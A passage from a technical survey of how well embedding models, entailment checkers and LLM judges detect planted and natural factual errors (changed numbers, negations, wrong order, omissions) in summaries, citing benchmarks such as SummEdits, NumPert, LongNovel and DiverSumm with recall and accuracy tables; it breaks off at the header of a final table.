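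An annotator checked a summary against its document. GPT-3.5-turbo then proposed many small edits, and the same annotator marked each result as correct, incorrect or unclear. The annotator already knew the document, so each judgement took little time, and adding a new field cost about $300. After the researchers removed the unclear cases, annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.92. The collection has 6,348 edited summaries from ten fields, including US bills, meetings and podcasts, and 37% of the summaries remained correct after editing.

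On this collection, SummaC had a balanced accuracy of only 59%, compared with 82% for GPT-4 and about 91% for humans. The results by type of harmful edit were:

| Detector | Changed entity or phrase | Opposite word | Invented fact | Added negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 57% | 57% | 55% | 57% |
| QAFactEval | 61% | 65% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 81% | 87% | 93% |

If every column uses the same correct summaries, GPT-4's false-alarm rate is the same in each. Recall makes up half of balanced accuracy, so if balanced accuracy is 10.5 points higher for negations than for changed entities, recall would be 21 points higher.

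That does not make negation errors easy to detect in general. Many summaries contained several types of edit, so a detector could get credit for catching a negation when it had reacted to something else. Average accuracy across detectors rose from 59% with one type of edit to 74% with four. The negation edits also added words such as "not", which a detector can react to. The inspection summary instead omitted one, leaving "The operator notified the regulator", which looks like any other sentence.

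Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, made harder pairs by having a model replace one phrase. They considered date changes, number changes and swaps of opposite words trivial, so they had GPT-4 Turbo identify these edits and removed them. The remaining errors were much harder for the specialised detectors. AlignScore was 57% accurate and MiniCheck 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 74%. All of the more than 20 LLMs missed the same 60 errors, mainly unsupported details, wrong inferences and slight shifts in meaning.

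The same study asked the models to explain what was wrong. Claude 3 Opus flagged 67% of the incorrect summaries, but its joint score for flagging and explaining the error was 49%. Of the faulty explanations that Thorat and colleagues examined, 45% attributed the error to an unrelated part of the text. A judge can therefore flag a summary correctly without finding the planted error.

### Changed numbers

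In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested LLM judges on numerical claims from fact-checking sources, each paired with its evidence. They edited the numbers in true claims and checked the edits by hand. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, meaning "false" where an edit made the claim false and "true" otherwise.

| Edit | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76% | 83% |
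| Harmful: random number | 100,000 becomes 423,823 | 89% | 97% |
| Harmful: wrong number in words | 12 becomes fifteen | 86% | 84% |
| Harmful: wrong approximate number | 1,025 becomes about 1,200 | 94% | 95% |
| Harmful: range without the true value | 25% becomes between 30% and 40% | 92% | 93% |
| Harmful: minus sign | 4% becomes −4% | 33% | 55% |
| Harmful: hidden digits | 100,000 becomes a row of # signs | 20% | 26% |
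| Harmless: same number in words | 12 becomes twelve | 77% | 80% |
| Harmless: correct rounding | 1,025 becomes about 1,000 | 75% | 61% |
| Harmless: range with the true value | 25% becomes between 20% and 30% | 73% | 44% |

Both judges caught most ordinary wrong numbers, but they also rejected many true claims. GPT-5 rejected 24% of the unedited true claims, so it may have rejected some of the harmful edits for reasons unrelated to the number. Gemini rejected 56% of the claims in which a correct range replaced the exact figure. Judges like these would probably catch the error in "41 of 212 valves failed" if they had the right sentence from the inspection report, but they might also reject the correct claim "about 7% of valves failed".

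The two lowest results come from unusual edits. A claim with hidden digits no longer states a number, so accepting it is arguably not a mistake. The minus-sign test had only 51 claims, and summaries usually contain "fell by 4%" rather than "−4%".

Examples in the prompt can change how readily a judge rejects claims. When the prompt included several edited claims, a version of Gemini that reasons before answering caught 88% of the minus signs, up from 59%. But its acceptance of unedited true claims fell from 72% to 63%.

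Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the test with GPT-5.4 Pro. It caught 90% of the random numbers and 39% of the minus signs, almost the same as GPT-5 the year before. They also trained a small open model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. After training only on unedited claims, it accepted 96% of the true claims but caught only 9% of the harmful edits, so it had learned to judge claims without checking their numbers. After training on edited claims as well, it caught 98% of the harmful edits and still accepted 93% of the true claims.

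The improvement depended on which edits the training included. A version trained only on approximate numbers caught 96% of the wrong approximations but only 31% of the wrong numbers written as words. A detector that does well on one kind of number error may therefore fail on another.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the relevant evidence with each claim, so the results don't show how well a judge would find that evidence in a long report. They also didn't test changes of unit, such as from kilograms to tonnes, and the main results don't separate dates from other numbers.

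### How models split numbers and dates

Part of the difficulty with numbers comes from the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens before a model processes it. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, give the example of "1,100", which can be split into the three tokens "1", "," and "100". The model then has to work out the size of the number from these pieces. If the inspection report said that inspectors tested 1,414 valves and the summary said 1,441, the two numbers might differ only in their last token.

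Splitting numbers into several tokens can't be the whole explanation. Most of the embedding models improved only slightly when Deng and colleagues wrote numbers out in words, which tokenisers usually split into more meaningful pieces. Many tokenisers also have single tokens for 14 and 41, so the error in the valve sentence may not involve splitting.

Dates written as strings of digits are especially easy to break up. *Date Fragments* (2025) compares how different models split "10271606", which means 27 October 1606. One of the tokenisers it covers, from the OLMo models, divides years into pairs of digits, such as "20" and "25". *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures such damage across languages with a score from 0 to 1:

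F = α₁ · split + α₂ · lost separator + α₃ · extra tokens + α₄ · distance from the ideal split

"Split" is 1 if the tokeniser breaks a unit such as "2024" and 0 otherwise. "Lost separator" works the same way. The researchers chose the weights α₁ to α₄ to match human ratings of how badly each date was broken up.

A tokeniser might split 03032026 into "030", "320" and "26", so no token matches the day, the month or the year. This doesn't explain an error such as "3 May" for "3 March", where the month is a separate word. The score also measures how a tokeniser treats dates, not how many wrong dates a detector misses. Among these tests, only the small one that preceded SummEdits reports separate results for wrong dates, and it had just 25 swapped dates and used detectors that are long outdated.

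### Why one digit or one "not" barely changes an embedding

Deng and colleagues tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in a number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62% for short decimals such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

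This task requires comparing sizes, which is harder than noticing that two numbers differ. A second experiment, closer to an error check, used 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had similarities close to 1, much higher than those between the same numbers on their own. The embedding mostly represents what the sentence is about, so the digits have little influence on it.

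Negation causes a similar problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces it to how these models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" occur in much the same contexts, so their embeddings are similar. If an embedding consisted of 1,000 numbers, each 1 or −1, and adding "not" reversed the sign of ten of them, the cosine similarity between the two embeddings would be (990 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.98.

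*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars with two edited versions. The version that changes "may be available" to "may very well be available" has a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while the negated version has a similarity of 0.98.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found the same pattern in a short headline, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of nine embedding models scored the negated headline as more similar to the original than a paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. All nine scores for the negated headline were at least 0.93. At the 0.90 threshold that Pawar and colleagues used for financial summaries, semantic entropy would have clustered the headline with its negation.

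The headline is an extreme case. In a larger set of close paraphrases, Cao found that the paraphrase was closer to the original than the negation was 77% of the time. For looser paraphrases, with a human similarity rating between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer about half the time. He suggests that embeddings contain information about negation but that it has too little weight in them. He improved the results without retraining the model by giving more weight to the numbers in the embedding that best separated negations from paraphrases.

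This insensitivity is useful for retrieval. A search for "The operator notified the regulator" should find "The operator did not notify the regulator", and the high similarity makes that likely. It becomes a problem when a program treats similarity as evidence of support. "41 of 212 valves failed" would then get a high score from the sentence that contradicts it, although simple number matching might catch the error.

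### Logical changes and LLM judges

LLM judges compare meanings more directly than embeddings do. *C2-Faith* (2026) used a model to rewrite one step in a correct chain of reasoning so that it still looked plausible but no longer followed logically. The three judges unanimously caught 79.8% of these changes. The test didn't use summaries, and the judges checked the logic of an argument rather than searching a long source for evidence.

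An LLM judge's score may also be a poor guide to how many errors a text contains. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes a test that introduced increasing amounts of factual change into written answers. Scores should fall as the changes increase, but LLM judges' scores fell less reliably than scores from methods that check an answer claim by claim, one of which used an entailment model.

### Harmless edits to long-document summaries

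Mujahid and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on long documents. They had GPT-4o rewrite 711 human-written summaries in seven ways that were supposed to keep the meaning. The rewrites paraphrased the text, simplified its sentences, replaced words with synonyms, used a smaller vocabulary, shortened the text, introduced logically equivalent negations, or added an unrelated sentence from the source. The originals came from three collections:

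- 260 summaries of science-fiction stories, with an average of 12.5 sentences
- 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, with an average of 4.2 sentences
- 100 answers that combine several computer science papers, with an average of 43.2 sentences

They scored each version with six automatic measures: BARTScore, AlignScore, MiniCheck, the simple and trained versions of SummaC, and UniEval, a model that answers questions about the quality of a text. The table gives the average score before and after the rewrite with negations.

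| Measure | Court judgments | Science-fiction stories | Computer science papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| SummaC, simple | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

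UniEval's average fell by 0.36 to 0.43 in every collection, while no other edit changed it by more than 0.04. MiniCheck's average fell most on court judgments, from well above its default threshold of 0.5 to below it. The other edits changed MiniCheck's averages by at most 0.07.

AlignScore was less stable under other edits. Paraphrasing lowered its average on court judgments from 0.52 to 0.38, as much as the negations did. Adding an unrelated sentence from the source raised most of the averages, probably because a copied sentence is easy to match. Including irrelevant text can therefore raise a summary's score.

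Rises in some summaries' scores can also cancel out falls in others when the changes are averaged. Mujahid and colleagues therefore calculated the size of each change regardless of direction. By this measure, scores were least stable on court judgments and most stable on the collection of scientific papers.

### Negation words and entailment models

If the negated versions kept their meaning, the lower scores were false alarms, possibly because of how entailment models are trained. People who write examples of contradictions often just add "not" to the original sentence, so a model may learn to associate negation words with contradiction. Such a model might give a low score to "The operator did not notify the regulator", even though the inspection report supports it. The association wouldn't help the model catch the error in "The operator notified the regulator", where the summary has dropped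 the "not".

A check in the same study seems to fit this explanation. The researchers used an entailment model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary. The model labelled 54% to 68% of sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, depending on the collection, but at most about 5% of sentences in the other rewrites.

But the model may have been right about many of them. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked by hand whether the rewrites stayed true. They also argue that a rewrite can spread a negation over several sentences, so that one sentence seems wrong by itself although the whole summary is correct. Their own example is hard to defend in this way, because it is a harmful edit that changes the claim that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" to the claim that they "do not learn" from them.

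If many negated versions were false, the large drops in UniEval and MiniCheck scores would be correct, and AlignScore's almost unchanged scores on stories and scientific papers would be missed errors. Without a human check, the study can't show which measures handle negation well. Its evidence is stronger on paraphrasing and simplification, where the entailment model found few contradictions.

### From sensitivity to recall

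Paired tests measure sensitivity, meaning how much a score changes when one detail changes. In use, a detector has only one version of the summary and flags it if the score is low enough. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4's balanced accuracy on SummEdits rose from 82% to 89% when it could see the correct original summary beside the edited one.

The edits may also be easier or harder to catch than a model's own mistakes. SummaC had a perfect result on 75 simple swaps but not on SummEdits, so simple planted errors can make a detector look better than it is. BUMP's human-written errors, however, seem harder to catch than model errors. Most measures had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.70 on them, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on errors that models made in summaries of similar articles. A summarisation model also gave BUMP's edited summaries a lower probability than its own, which suggests it would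 rarely have written them.

Researchers also choose how many errors of each type to include, so a test's overall result may not apply to an organisation whose summaries contain a different mix. Most of these tests use short sources or supply the relevant evidence, so they don't measure how often a detector misses an error because it fails to find the right page.

Failing a paired test is more conclusive than passing one. If a detector gives both versions in every pair the same score, such as "The operator notified the regulator" and "The operator did not notify the regulator", no threshold can separate the false version from the true one. Its recall on the edited sentences can be no higher than its false-alarm rate on the originals.

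## Experiments with errors planted in summaries of long documents

Researchers test detectors on whole books and reports by planting errors in summaries of them and giving the detectors the full source. *LongNovel* (August 2026) has the most detailed results. Its test set contains 600 summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Half of the summaries are faithful, and the other half contain hallucinations, which fall into eight types.

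### How researchers plant errors at scale

Researchers plant errors in a summary that people have written or checked. Writing one for a whole novel is slow, so *LongNovel* starts with summaries of shorter sections. For 29 Chinese novels, one annotator summarised each passage of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and two others corrected the result. The English texts are book chapters with human-written summaries from BookSum, an existing collection. A program joined neighbouring passages until they reached about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro then produced condensed summaries of 900 to 1,500 words and revised them if they strayed from the human ones.

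GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a human-written summary and a prompt to plant one type of error in it. The prompt asked for the altered summary, the false sentence and the correct content. The false sentence and the correct content serve as the label, so nobody has to search a novel to find the error.

| Type | What the prompt tells the model to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
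| Entity | A name, a pronoun, or who did what to whom | Edward Ferrars becomes Robert Ferrars |
| Number | A quantity, age, date or amount | 60 minutes becomes one minute |
| Relation | How two people are related | A teacher becomes a father |
| Logical inversion | A statement into its opposite | A person who was not rescued is rescued |
| Event | A verb or an outcome | A discussion becomes a fight |
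| Order of events | The sequence of two events | An attack comes before the raid that preceded it |
| Cause | Cause and effect trade places, or unrelated events become linked | Buying flowers causes someone else's dinner invitation |
| Fabrication | One invented sentence, or an earlier event told again as new | A scene that is not in the novel |

The published counts imply that 156 of the faulty test summaries contain planted errors and the other 144 contain natural ones. GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o wrote the summaries with natural errors when summarising the novels in the usual way. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored these summaries independently, and Gemini 3 Flash made the final decision.

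Two annotators also checked 204 of the test summaries. Their agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was 0.918, where 1 is perfect. They saw each faulty summary beside a faithful counterpart, which makes errors much easier to find than in ordinary use.

The labels in *LongNovel* use a scale from 0 to 5, and a summary scoring 3 or more counts as faithful. A score of 3 allows generalisations, changes of tone or degree, and simplified causes. A summary that turned "may acquire" into "will acquire" could therefore pass as faithful, so *LongNovel* can't show how well judges catch lost qualifications. It also doesn't cover omissions.

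### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Like the judges that Thorat and colleagues tested, those in *LongNovel* sometimes flag the wrong sentence. The recorded examples all come from faithful summaries. GLM-4-9B flagged a change from "striking Alec with her glove" to the same phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked "eldest brother" as a number error, although its explanation confirmed that the man was the eldest brother. Both verdicts would have counted as correct if the summaries had contained a real error elsewhere.

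The false-alarm rate gives a rough idea of how often this happens. On the longest texts, GPT-5.2-chat flagged 78% of the hallucinated summaries and 30% of the faithful ones. Suppose it raises a mistaken objection to 30% of all summaries, independently of whether it finds a real error. If d is the share of hallucinated summaries in which it finds a real error, then

0.78 = 1 − (1 − 0.30)(1 − d)

and d is about 0.69. Some 9 of the 78 percentage points would then come from mistaken objections alone.

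*LongNovel* avoids this problem in its results by type, where it counts an error as found only if the judge's explanation points to the same fact as the label. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) makes this the main measure. Detectors describe each error in words, and GPT-4o matches the descriptions to a list of known errors. Recall is the share of known errors that the detector described. When people checked the matching, it had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92, so even a perfect detector might appear to miss about 8% of the errors.

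Some summaries in *LongNovel* contain three types of planted error, and a judge needs to find only one to reach the correct verdict. A judge with an independent 50% chance of finding each error would flag 87.5% of these summaries while missing half of the errors.

### Accuracy as the source gets longer

The table gives balanced accuracy on *LongNovel* by length of source, with the summary placed after the novel in the prompt.

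| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.755 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.588 | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.517 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |

The developers describe a downward trend as sources get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash did better on the longest texts than on the shortest. Each of the two longest lengths has only 100 summaries. GPT-5.2-chat's drop from 0.785 to 0.740 could be chance, since the 95% margins of error are about ±0.06 and ±0.09 respectively. DeepSeek-v4-flash's rise is the same size and could also be chance.

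The change is clearer for DeepSeek-v3, whose recall fell from 58% to 36% between the shortest and longest texts, while the share of faithful summaries it accepted rose from 93% to 98%. Length was apparently not a serious handicap for its successor, DeepSeek-v4-flash, which had a recall of 82% on the longest texts and still accepted 84% of the faithful summaries.

The columns differ not only in length but also in the share of hallucinated summaries whose errors were planted, which is 48% at 16,000 tokens, 61% at 32,000, 54% at 64,000 and 40% at 100,000. If planted errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones, accuracy would vary between columns even for a judge that handled all lengths equally well.

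Missing scores are the likely cause of MiniCheck's results below 0.5. At 16,000 tokens, it approved nearly everything, including 98% of the hallucinated summaries. At 100,000 tokens, it caught none of the 50 hallucinated summaries and accepted only 62% of the faithful ones. *LongNovel* counts a missing score as a wrong answer for faithful and hallucinated summaries alike. The developers attribute Llama 3.1 8B's balanced accuracy of zero on the two longest sets to missing scores. The longest texts also far exceed the 32,000 tokens that MiniCheck-7B accepts.

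Weak judges can fail on much shorter sources too. Liu, Halder and colleagues used GPT-4o to plant errors in about half of a set of BookSum summaries, either by adding an invented sentence or by rewriting one to contradict the original. The source chapters averaged only 5,101 tokens, yet GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries with a balanced accuracy of just 0.57. Only 50% of the summaries that AlignScore flagged were hallucinated, compared with 52% of the whole test set, so flagging at random would have done as well. DeepSeek-v3 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini on texts twenty times as long, although the two tests contain different errors.

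Liu, Halder and colleagues trained their own small detector on the same kinds of planted error and report a balanced accuracy of 0.67. But the precision and recall they report (54.5% and 73.2%) imply about 0.53, so the size of the detector's lead is uncertain. They don't give separate results for invented and contradictory sentences.

### Numbers, order, causes and negation

Judges on *LongNovel* found wrong numbers and events most easily. GPT-5.2-chat caught 82.81% of the number errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 78.71% of the event errors. Wrong order and wrong causes were generally the hardest to find. GPT-5.2-chat caught 36.25% of the order errors, and MiniCheck caught no order or cause errors.

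A wrong number often contradicts a single passage, but when a summary puts two events in the wrong order, it may still describe each one correctly. The judge then has to find both passages and work out which event came first, which can be harder when a novel tells events out of sequence. The two human annotators also agreed least on order errors, with a kappa of 0.82, compared with 1.00 for number and cause errors.

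Even number errors can go undetected when the wrong figure appears elsewhere in the source. In one *LongNovel* summary, an emperor sends 70,000 troops to put down a rebellion. In the novel, he takes 40,000, and the 70,000 are going to a different war. DeepSeek-v4 gave the summary the top score of 5.

*LongNovel* has no separate error type for calendar dates. Its prompt for planting number errors covers quantities, ages, dates and amounts, and one variant replaces a date with an interval such as "three months later". The 83% recall for numbers is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would catch "3 May" in place of "3 March".

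*LongNovel* classes negation errors as logical inversions and shows recall for that type only in a chart. The type covers more than a lost "not". In one example, a woman persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing, but the altered summary says she persuades him to provide for them generously. Inversions occur in only 16 of the 204 summaries that the annotators checked. If a judge found 8 of those 16, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from 28% to 72%.

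*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open models on summaries of dialogues, with a separate prompt for each error type. All but one of the judges were fairly good at noticing conversation turns in the wrong order, but all of them struggled with changed meaning. This suggests that wrong order is hard to detect mainly when the events are far apart in a long text, although the separate prompt for order may also have helped. GPT-5.2-chat and DeepSeek-v4-flash are the newest judges in any of these studies. Stronger models have appeared since and may catch a larger share of each error type.

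### Where the summary goes in the prompt

*LongNovel* also tested prompts with the summary before the novel instead of after it. With the summary first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy fell from 0.755 to 0.590 on the shortest texts and from 0.680 to 0.400 at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2-chat lost at most 0.03 at any length. A few small models improved, including Qwen3-8B, which rose from 0.480 to 0.590 on the longest texts.

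The developers attribute the effect of the summary's position to models failing to connect a summary at the start with the long text that follows. Models may also lose track of the task. In one case among the longest texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a synopsis of the novel instead of judging the summary. Putting the summary last is safer, but the size of the effect varies so much that each judge needs its own test.

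Asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict also had mixed effects. On the longest texts, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.670 to 0.750 and lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610.

### Checking a summary in pieces

A judge can also check a few sentences at a time. *LongNovel* splits the summary into segments of about 75 characters, keeping sentences whole, and uses embeddings to match each segment to a place in the novel. It assumes that the summary follows the order of the story. The judge scores each segment against the text around that place and, if the score is low, checks the segment again against the whole novel. The summary fails if any segment fails both checks.

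| Judge and length | Recall, whole summary | False alarms, whole summary | Recall, in pieces | False alarms, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat, 64,000 tokens | 80% | 18% | 86% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2-chat, 100,000 tokens | 78% | 30% | 82% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-v3, 64,000 tokens | 38% | 2% | 86% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-v3, 100,000 tokens | 36% | 2% | 92% | 92% |

With GPT-5.2-chat, checking in pieces caught slightly more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. With DeepSeek-v3, it was useless. On the longest texts, DeepSeek-v3 flagged 92% of both the hallucinated and the faithful summaries, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. Judged by recall alone, this would have looked like the best result in the table.

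DeepSeek-v3 failed because false alarms accumulated across each summary's segments. If a summary has 20 segments, a false-alarm rate of 9% per segment is enough to reject 85% of faultless summaries. Missing context can't be the main cause of the false alarms, because a second check against the whole novel had to confirm each one. Longer segments mean fewer decisions, and DeepSeek-v3's accuracy rose steadily with segment length up to 150 characters, the longest tested. GPT-5.2-chat did best with segments of 75 or 100 characters.

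The windows were also very large. For 64,000-token documents, the average input per check was 36,000 to 38,000 tokens, more than half of the text. So these results don't show what happens when a detector retrieves only a few sentences.

Other studies report mixed results from splitting. Liu, Halder and colleagues compared direct prompting of GPT-4o-mini with RefChecker, which uses the same model to extract claims and check each one. RefChecker was less accurate (0.54 compared with 0.57) and about five times slower. But *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that checking segments significantly improved detection on the summaries in HaluEval, another test collection. The *LongNovel* results suggest that the findings differ because splitting gives a judge more chances both to find an error and to raise a false alarm, so it helps only if the judge rarely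 makes mistakes on a single piece.

### Removed information in bug reports

*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, Patil and colleagues, 2026) includes omissions among the errors it tests and reports results for them, whereas *LongNovel* leaves them out. The study used bug reports from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Each report has three sections: the steps that reproduce the fault, what the software did, and what it should have done. Mistral-7B rewrote each report as one paragraph. That paragraph then served as the source and the original report as its summary, so the sources are short.

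The researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports because the paragraph had lost too much information. In 3,800 of the rest, they had a model alter one section by adding or removing information or changing the order of the steps. They then trained several models to detect the alterations. The best, Ministral-3B, was 90% accurate at judging whether a report had been altered.

| Planted change | Number planted | Recall | Precision |
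|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | 1,684 | 95% | 100% |
| Changed order of steps | 433 | 89% | 96% |
| Removed information | 1,683 | 38% | 83% |

Nirujan and colleagues examined 163 wrong predictions and attributed 73 of them to missing or implicit information that was hard to notice. The detector had seen many removals in training but still missed most of them, even though the source was only one paragraph long. The task would probably be harder with an 80-page report, which contains far more material that a good summary should leave out.

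Order errors were much easier to detect here than in *LongNovel*, with a recall of 89% compared with 36%. The steps in a bug report form a short list, and the detector had been trained on this kind of change. Recall on order errors in one kind of document is thus a poor guide to recall in another.

The planted set also has equal numbers of removals and additions, unlike natural errors. When the researchers had Llama 3.2 summarise 80 real bug reports, they found missing information in 47.9% of the summary segments and invented content in 12.3%. The recall figures in the table would average 67% with the planted mix, but 50% with the natural ratio of about four omissions to one addition.

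### Naming the type of a known error

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, planted single errors in short summaries of dialogues in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Each model was given the correct summary beside the altered one and only had to choose the type of error from three options, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The results therefore measure how well models classify an error, not how often they detect one, even though they look like recall by type.

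| Model, English summaries | Entity | Relation | Invented statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87% | 75% | 63% |

GPT-4o had also planted the errors, which may have helped it recognise them, but the order of difficulty was the same for the other models. All the models did worse in Hindi, where GPT-4o correctly labelled 60% of the invented statements.

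Invented statements came last here, whereas added information was the easiest type in the bug reports. These results are compatible because a model can detect an invented statement but label it a relation error. The relation class is also very broad. Under the formal definition Abdaljalil and colleagues use, it includes a changed date, quantity or negation as well as a wrong verb, cause or order. GPT-4o's 79% therefore doesn't show how well it handles any one of these errors.

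### How planted errors differ from natural ones

Planting errors gives researchers enough examples of types that a summarising model might produce only occasionally, and they know where each error is, which is hard to establish for natural errors. But a model would hardly ever make some of the planted errors. The prompt for planting causal errors in *LongNovel* includes an example to follow, in which one person buying a bouquet causes another to invite a third to dinner. Causal errors were among the types that judges missed most, even though errors like this ought to be easy to spot.

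Planted text may also differ in style from the text around it. Liu, Halder and colleagues report that average perplexity under a small language model fell from 18.52 to 18.26 after planting, which they take as a sign of fluent, high-quality edits. The drop also means the altered summaries were slightly more predictable than the human originals, so a detector trained on these examples might learn to recognise GPT-4o's sentences without comparing them with the source. Having GPT-4o also rewrite a sentence in the faithful summaries, without changing its meaning, would remove most of this clue.

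In *LongNovel*, Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 0.577 at 16,000 tokens after training only on summaries that models had written in the usual way. Adding planted errors to the training data raised this to 0.773. But the planted errors in the training and test sets came from the same prompts, so the model may have become better at checking summaries, at recognising these particular edits, or both.

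Natural errors, unlike planted ones, have to be found before they can be used to test a detector. In *LongNovel*, if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all missed an error and no person caught it later, the summary could be labelled faithful, and a better judge would then get no credit for finding the error. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) warns against treating benchmark labels as fixed truth for similar reasons, and favours having people decide disputed cases.

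*LongNovel* doesn't report separate results for its 156 summaries with planted errors and its 144 with natural ones. Both groups share sources and judges, so comparing their recall for each error type would directly test whether planted errors are a good substitute for natural ones.

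## Human-labelled errors in machine-written summaries

The most direct test of a detector uses natural errors that people have found and labelled. Annotators read the source, mark each hallucination in a machine-written summary and assign it a type. Researchers run detectors on the same summaries and count how many of the marked errors the detectors flag. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, note that natural errors are closer to those that occur when a detector is in use, but their number and type are harder to control. A test set may therefore have hundreds of unsupported additions and only a handful of wrong dates.

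### Four collections of long-document summaries

Zhong and Litman ran 11 detectors on four such collections. The detectors include AlignScore, INFUSE, versions of MiniCheck, and LLM judges based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models that wrote the summaries all date from 2023 or earlier. The table's agreement column gives kappa or a similar measure of agreement between annotators.

| Collection | Summaries | Average source length in words | Writing models | Agreement | GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on sentences |
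|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverSumm (government reports, scientific papers) | 293 | 2,008 and 4,407 | BART, PEGASUS | 0.52 | 75% |
| LongEval (stories, medical papers) | 80 | 7,457 and 3,888 | BART, LongT5 and similar | 0.74 and 0.53 | 89% |
| US bills and medical papers | 200 | 1,681 and 1,797 | Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 | 0.17 and 0.11 | 62% |
| UniSumEval (five kinds of text) | 980 | 978 to 6,296 | Nine models, from BART to GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 76% |

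GPT-4o did worst on the bills and medical papers, where the annotators also agreed least. Those annotators were two lawyers and two doctors, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Agreement scores of this kind tend to be low when errors are rare, but a detector can't score well against labels that two experts would have assigned differently.

### Recall by error type

Only DiverSumm and UniSumEval have error-type labels. DiverSumm uses the typology of Pagnoni and colleagues. The next table shows how many of the errors in DiverSumm three detectors caught. FineSurE is an LLM judge that gives a reason and an error type for each sentence. StructScore here means the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, modified to divide the source along its structure and to adjust each sentence's score according to the sentence's role in the summary.

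| Type | Errors | AlignScore | FineSurE | StructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 117 | 74% | 90% | 79% |
| Grammar so bad that the sentence has no meaning | 83 | 66% | 93% | 71% |
| Unsupported addition | 48 | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Link between statements (order, cause) | 35 | 91% | 74% | 80% |
| Verb or relation | 15 | 73% | 93% | 93% |
| Circumstance (time, place) | 13 | 92% | 85% | 100% |
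| Pronoun or other reference | 9 | 56% | 100% | 89% |

These figures are high partly because the detectors flagged a large share of all sentences. Annotators found errors in 320 of the 3,143 sentences, while AlignScore flagged 1,388, FineSurE 1,312 and StructScore 1,082. Subtracting the errors they caught leaves false-alarm rates of about 40%, 36% and 29%. A detector that flagged 40% of sentences at random would catch about 40% of each error type.

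Some of the percentages are nearly uninformative because they are based on so few errors. There were only 13 errors of circumstance, so the difference between AlignScore's 92% and FineSurE's 85% is a single error. The 95% confidence intervals are 67% to 99% for AlignScore and 58% to 96% for FineSurE. Zhong and Litman found statistically significant differences between these two detectors only for entity and grammar errors.

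UniSumEval has four types of error, and its annotators marked 392 errors in 5,299 sentences. Its definitions use a short example text about a historic library.

| Type | Example of an error | Errors | AlignScore | FineSurE | MiniCheck-7B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
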